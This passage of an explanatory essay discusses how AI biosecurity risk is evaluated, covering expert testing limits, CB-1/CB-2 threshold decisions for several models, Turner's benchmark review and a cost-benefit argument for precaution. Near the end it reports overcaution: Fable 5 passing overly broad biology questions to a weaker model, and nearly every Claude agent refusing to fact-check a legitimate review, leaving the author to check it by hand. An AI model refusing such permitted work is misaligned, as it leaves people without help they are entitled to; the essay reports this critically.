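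Human experts can notice weaknesses that a fixed test would miss, so relying on them is reasonable. But expert testing sessions are few, their results depend on who takes part and how well they use the model, and outsiders usually can't repeat them. As with any negative result, a threshold decision based on experts' failure to get dangerous help could be wrong because someone else might succeed.

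In a November review of Fable and Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. That doubt is reasonable, because testers design tasks around abilities they can foresee and may have only weeks with a model before its release. SecureBio had three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra and found mostly small changes, but we can't infer from them that the next change will also be gradual.

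Mowshowitz was less sure about OpenAI's decision. He doubted that GPT-6.2 deserved the Critical label for biology but added, "I am not so confident that they don't." The label mattered less than usual in practice because both models had already reached Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

According to the summary site gentic.news, Anthropic also introduced protections against both CB-1 and CB-2 risks with Mythos 5, although it judged that the model met only CB-1, the lower threshold. The site argues that gaps in measurement make it more likely that a threshold will be judged "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would correct this by requiring action on weaker evidence. Such levels would help only if the tests could detect partial progress, which is hard when the evidence is mostly an expert's overall impression.

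The decision matters more for models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in biology. If the judgement on CB-2 were wrong, those safeguards might still stop Fable's users from causing harm. Preventing harm with Mythos would depend more on whom Anthropic gives access to.

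### Turner's review and the case for precaution

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. The review grew out of notes on benchmarks, trials with people, attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from models, developers' safety frameworks, and the checks that companies make before selling synthetic DNA.

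A simple formula shows why that range of evidence is necessary:

added risk = number of attempts × (chance of success with a model − chance without one) × harm if an attempt succeeds

Benchmarks provide indirect evidence about the chance of success with a model. Trials like Hong and colleagues' measure more directly how much a model changes that chance, but only for harmless tasks and only part of a project. Neither can show how many people would attempt an attack. The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, although easily available help might encourage more people to try. Checks on DNA orders could lower the chance of success with or without a model, so the same model might add less risk in a country with good checks than in one without.

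Given this uncertainty, policymakers could wait for better evidence before restricting models, or restrict them sooner as a precaution because the evidence could come too late. Harvard's Belfer Center asks readers to imagine a biological attack by one person with minimal training, and warns that such a threat is "closer than policymakers assume." This scenario doesn't measure the risk, and the low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial are evidence against it for mid-2025 models.

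However, a safeguard can be worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely. If a successful attack would cost a trillion dollars, a safeguard that costs $100 million a year is worthwhile if it lowers the annual chance of one by more than 0.01 percentage points. No existing test could detect a change that small, so requiring measured proof of danger would in practice rule out most safeguards.

The same arithmetic could justify almost any restriction if the imagined harm were large enough, so the drawbacks of restrictions have to be weighed too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model "sometimes comically" broad. Turner ran into this problem while writing the review, when using a group of Claude agents to check its facts and statistics against the original papers. Nearly every model Turner tried refused because of the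 subject matter, and Turner eventually checked the review by hand.
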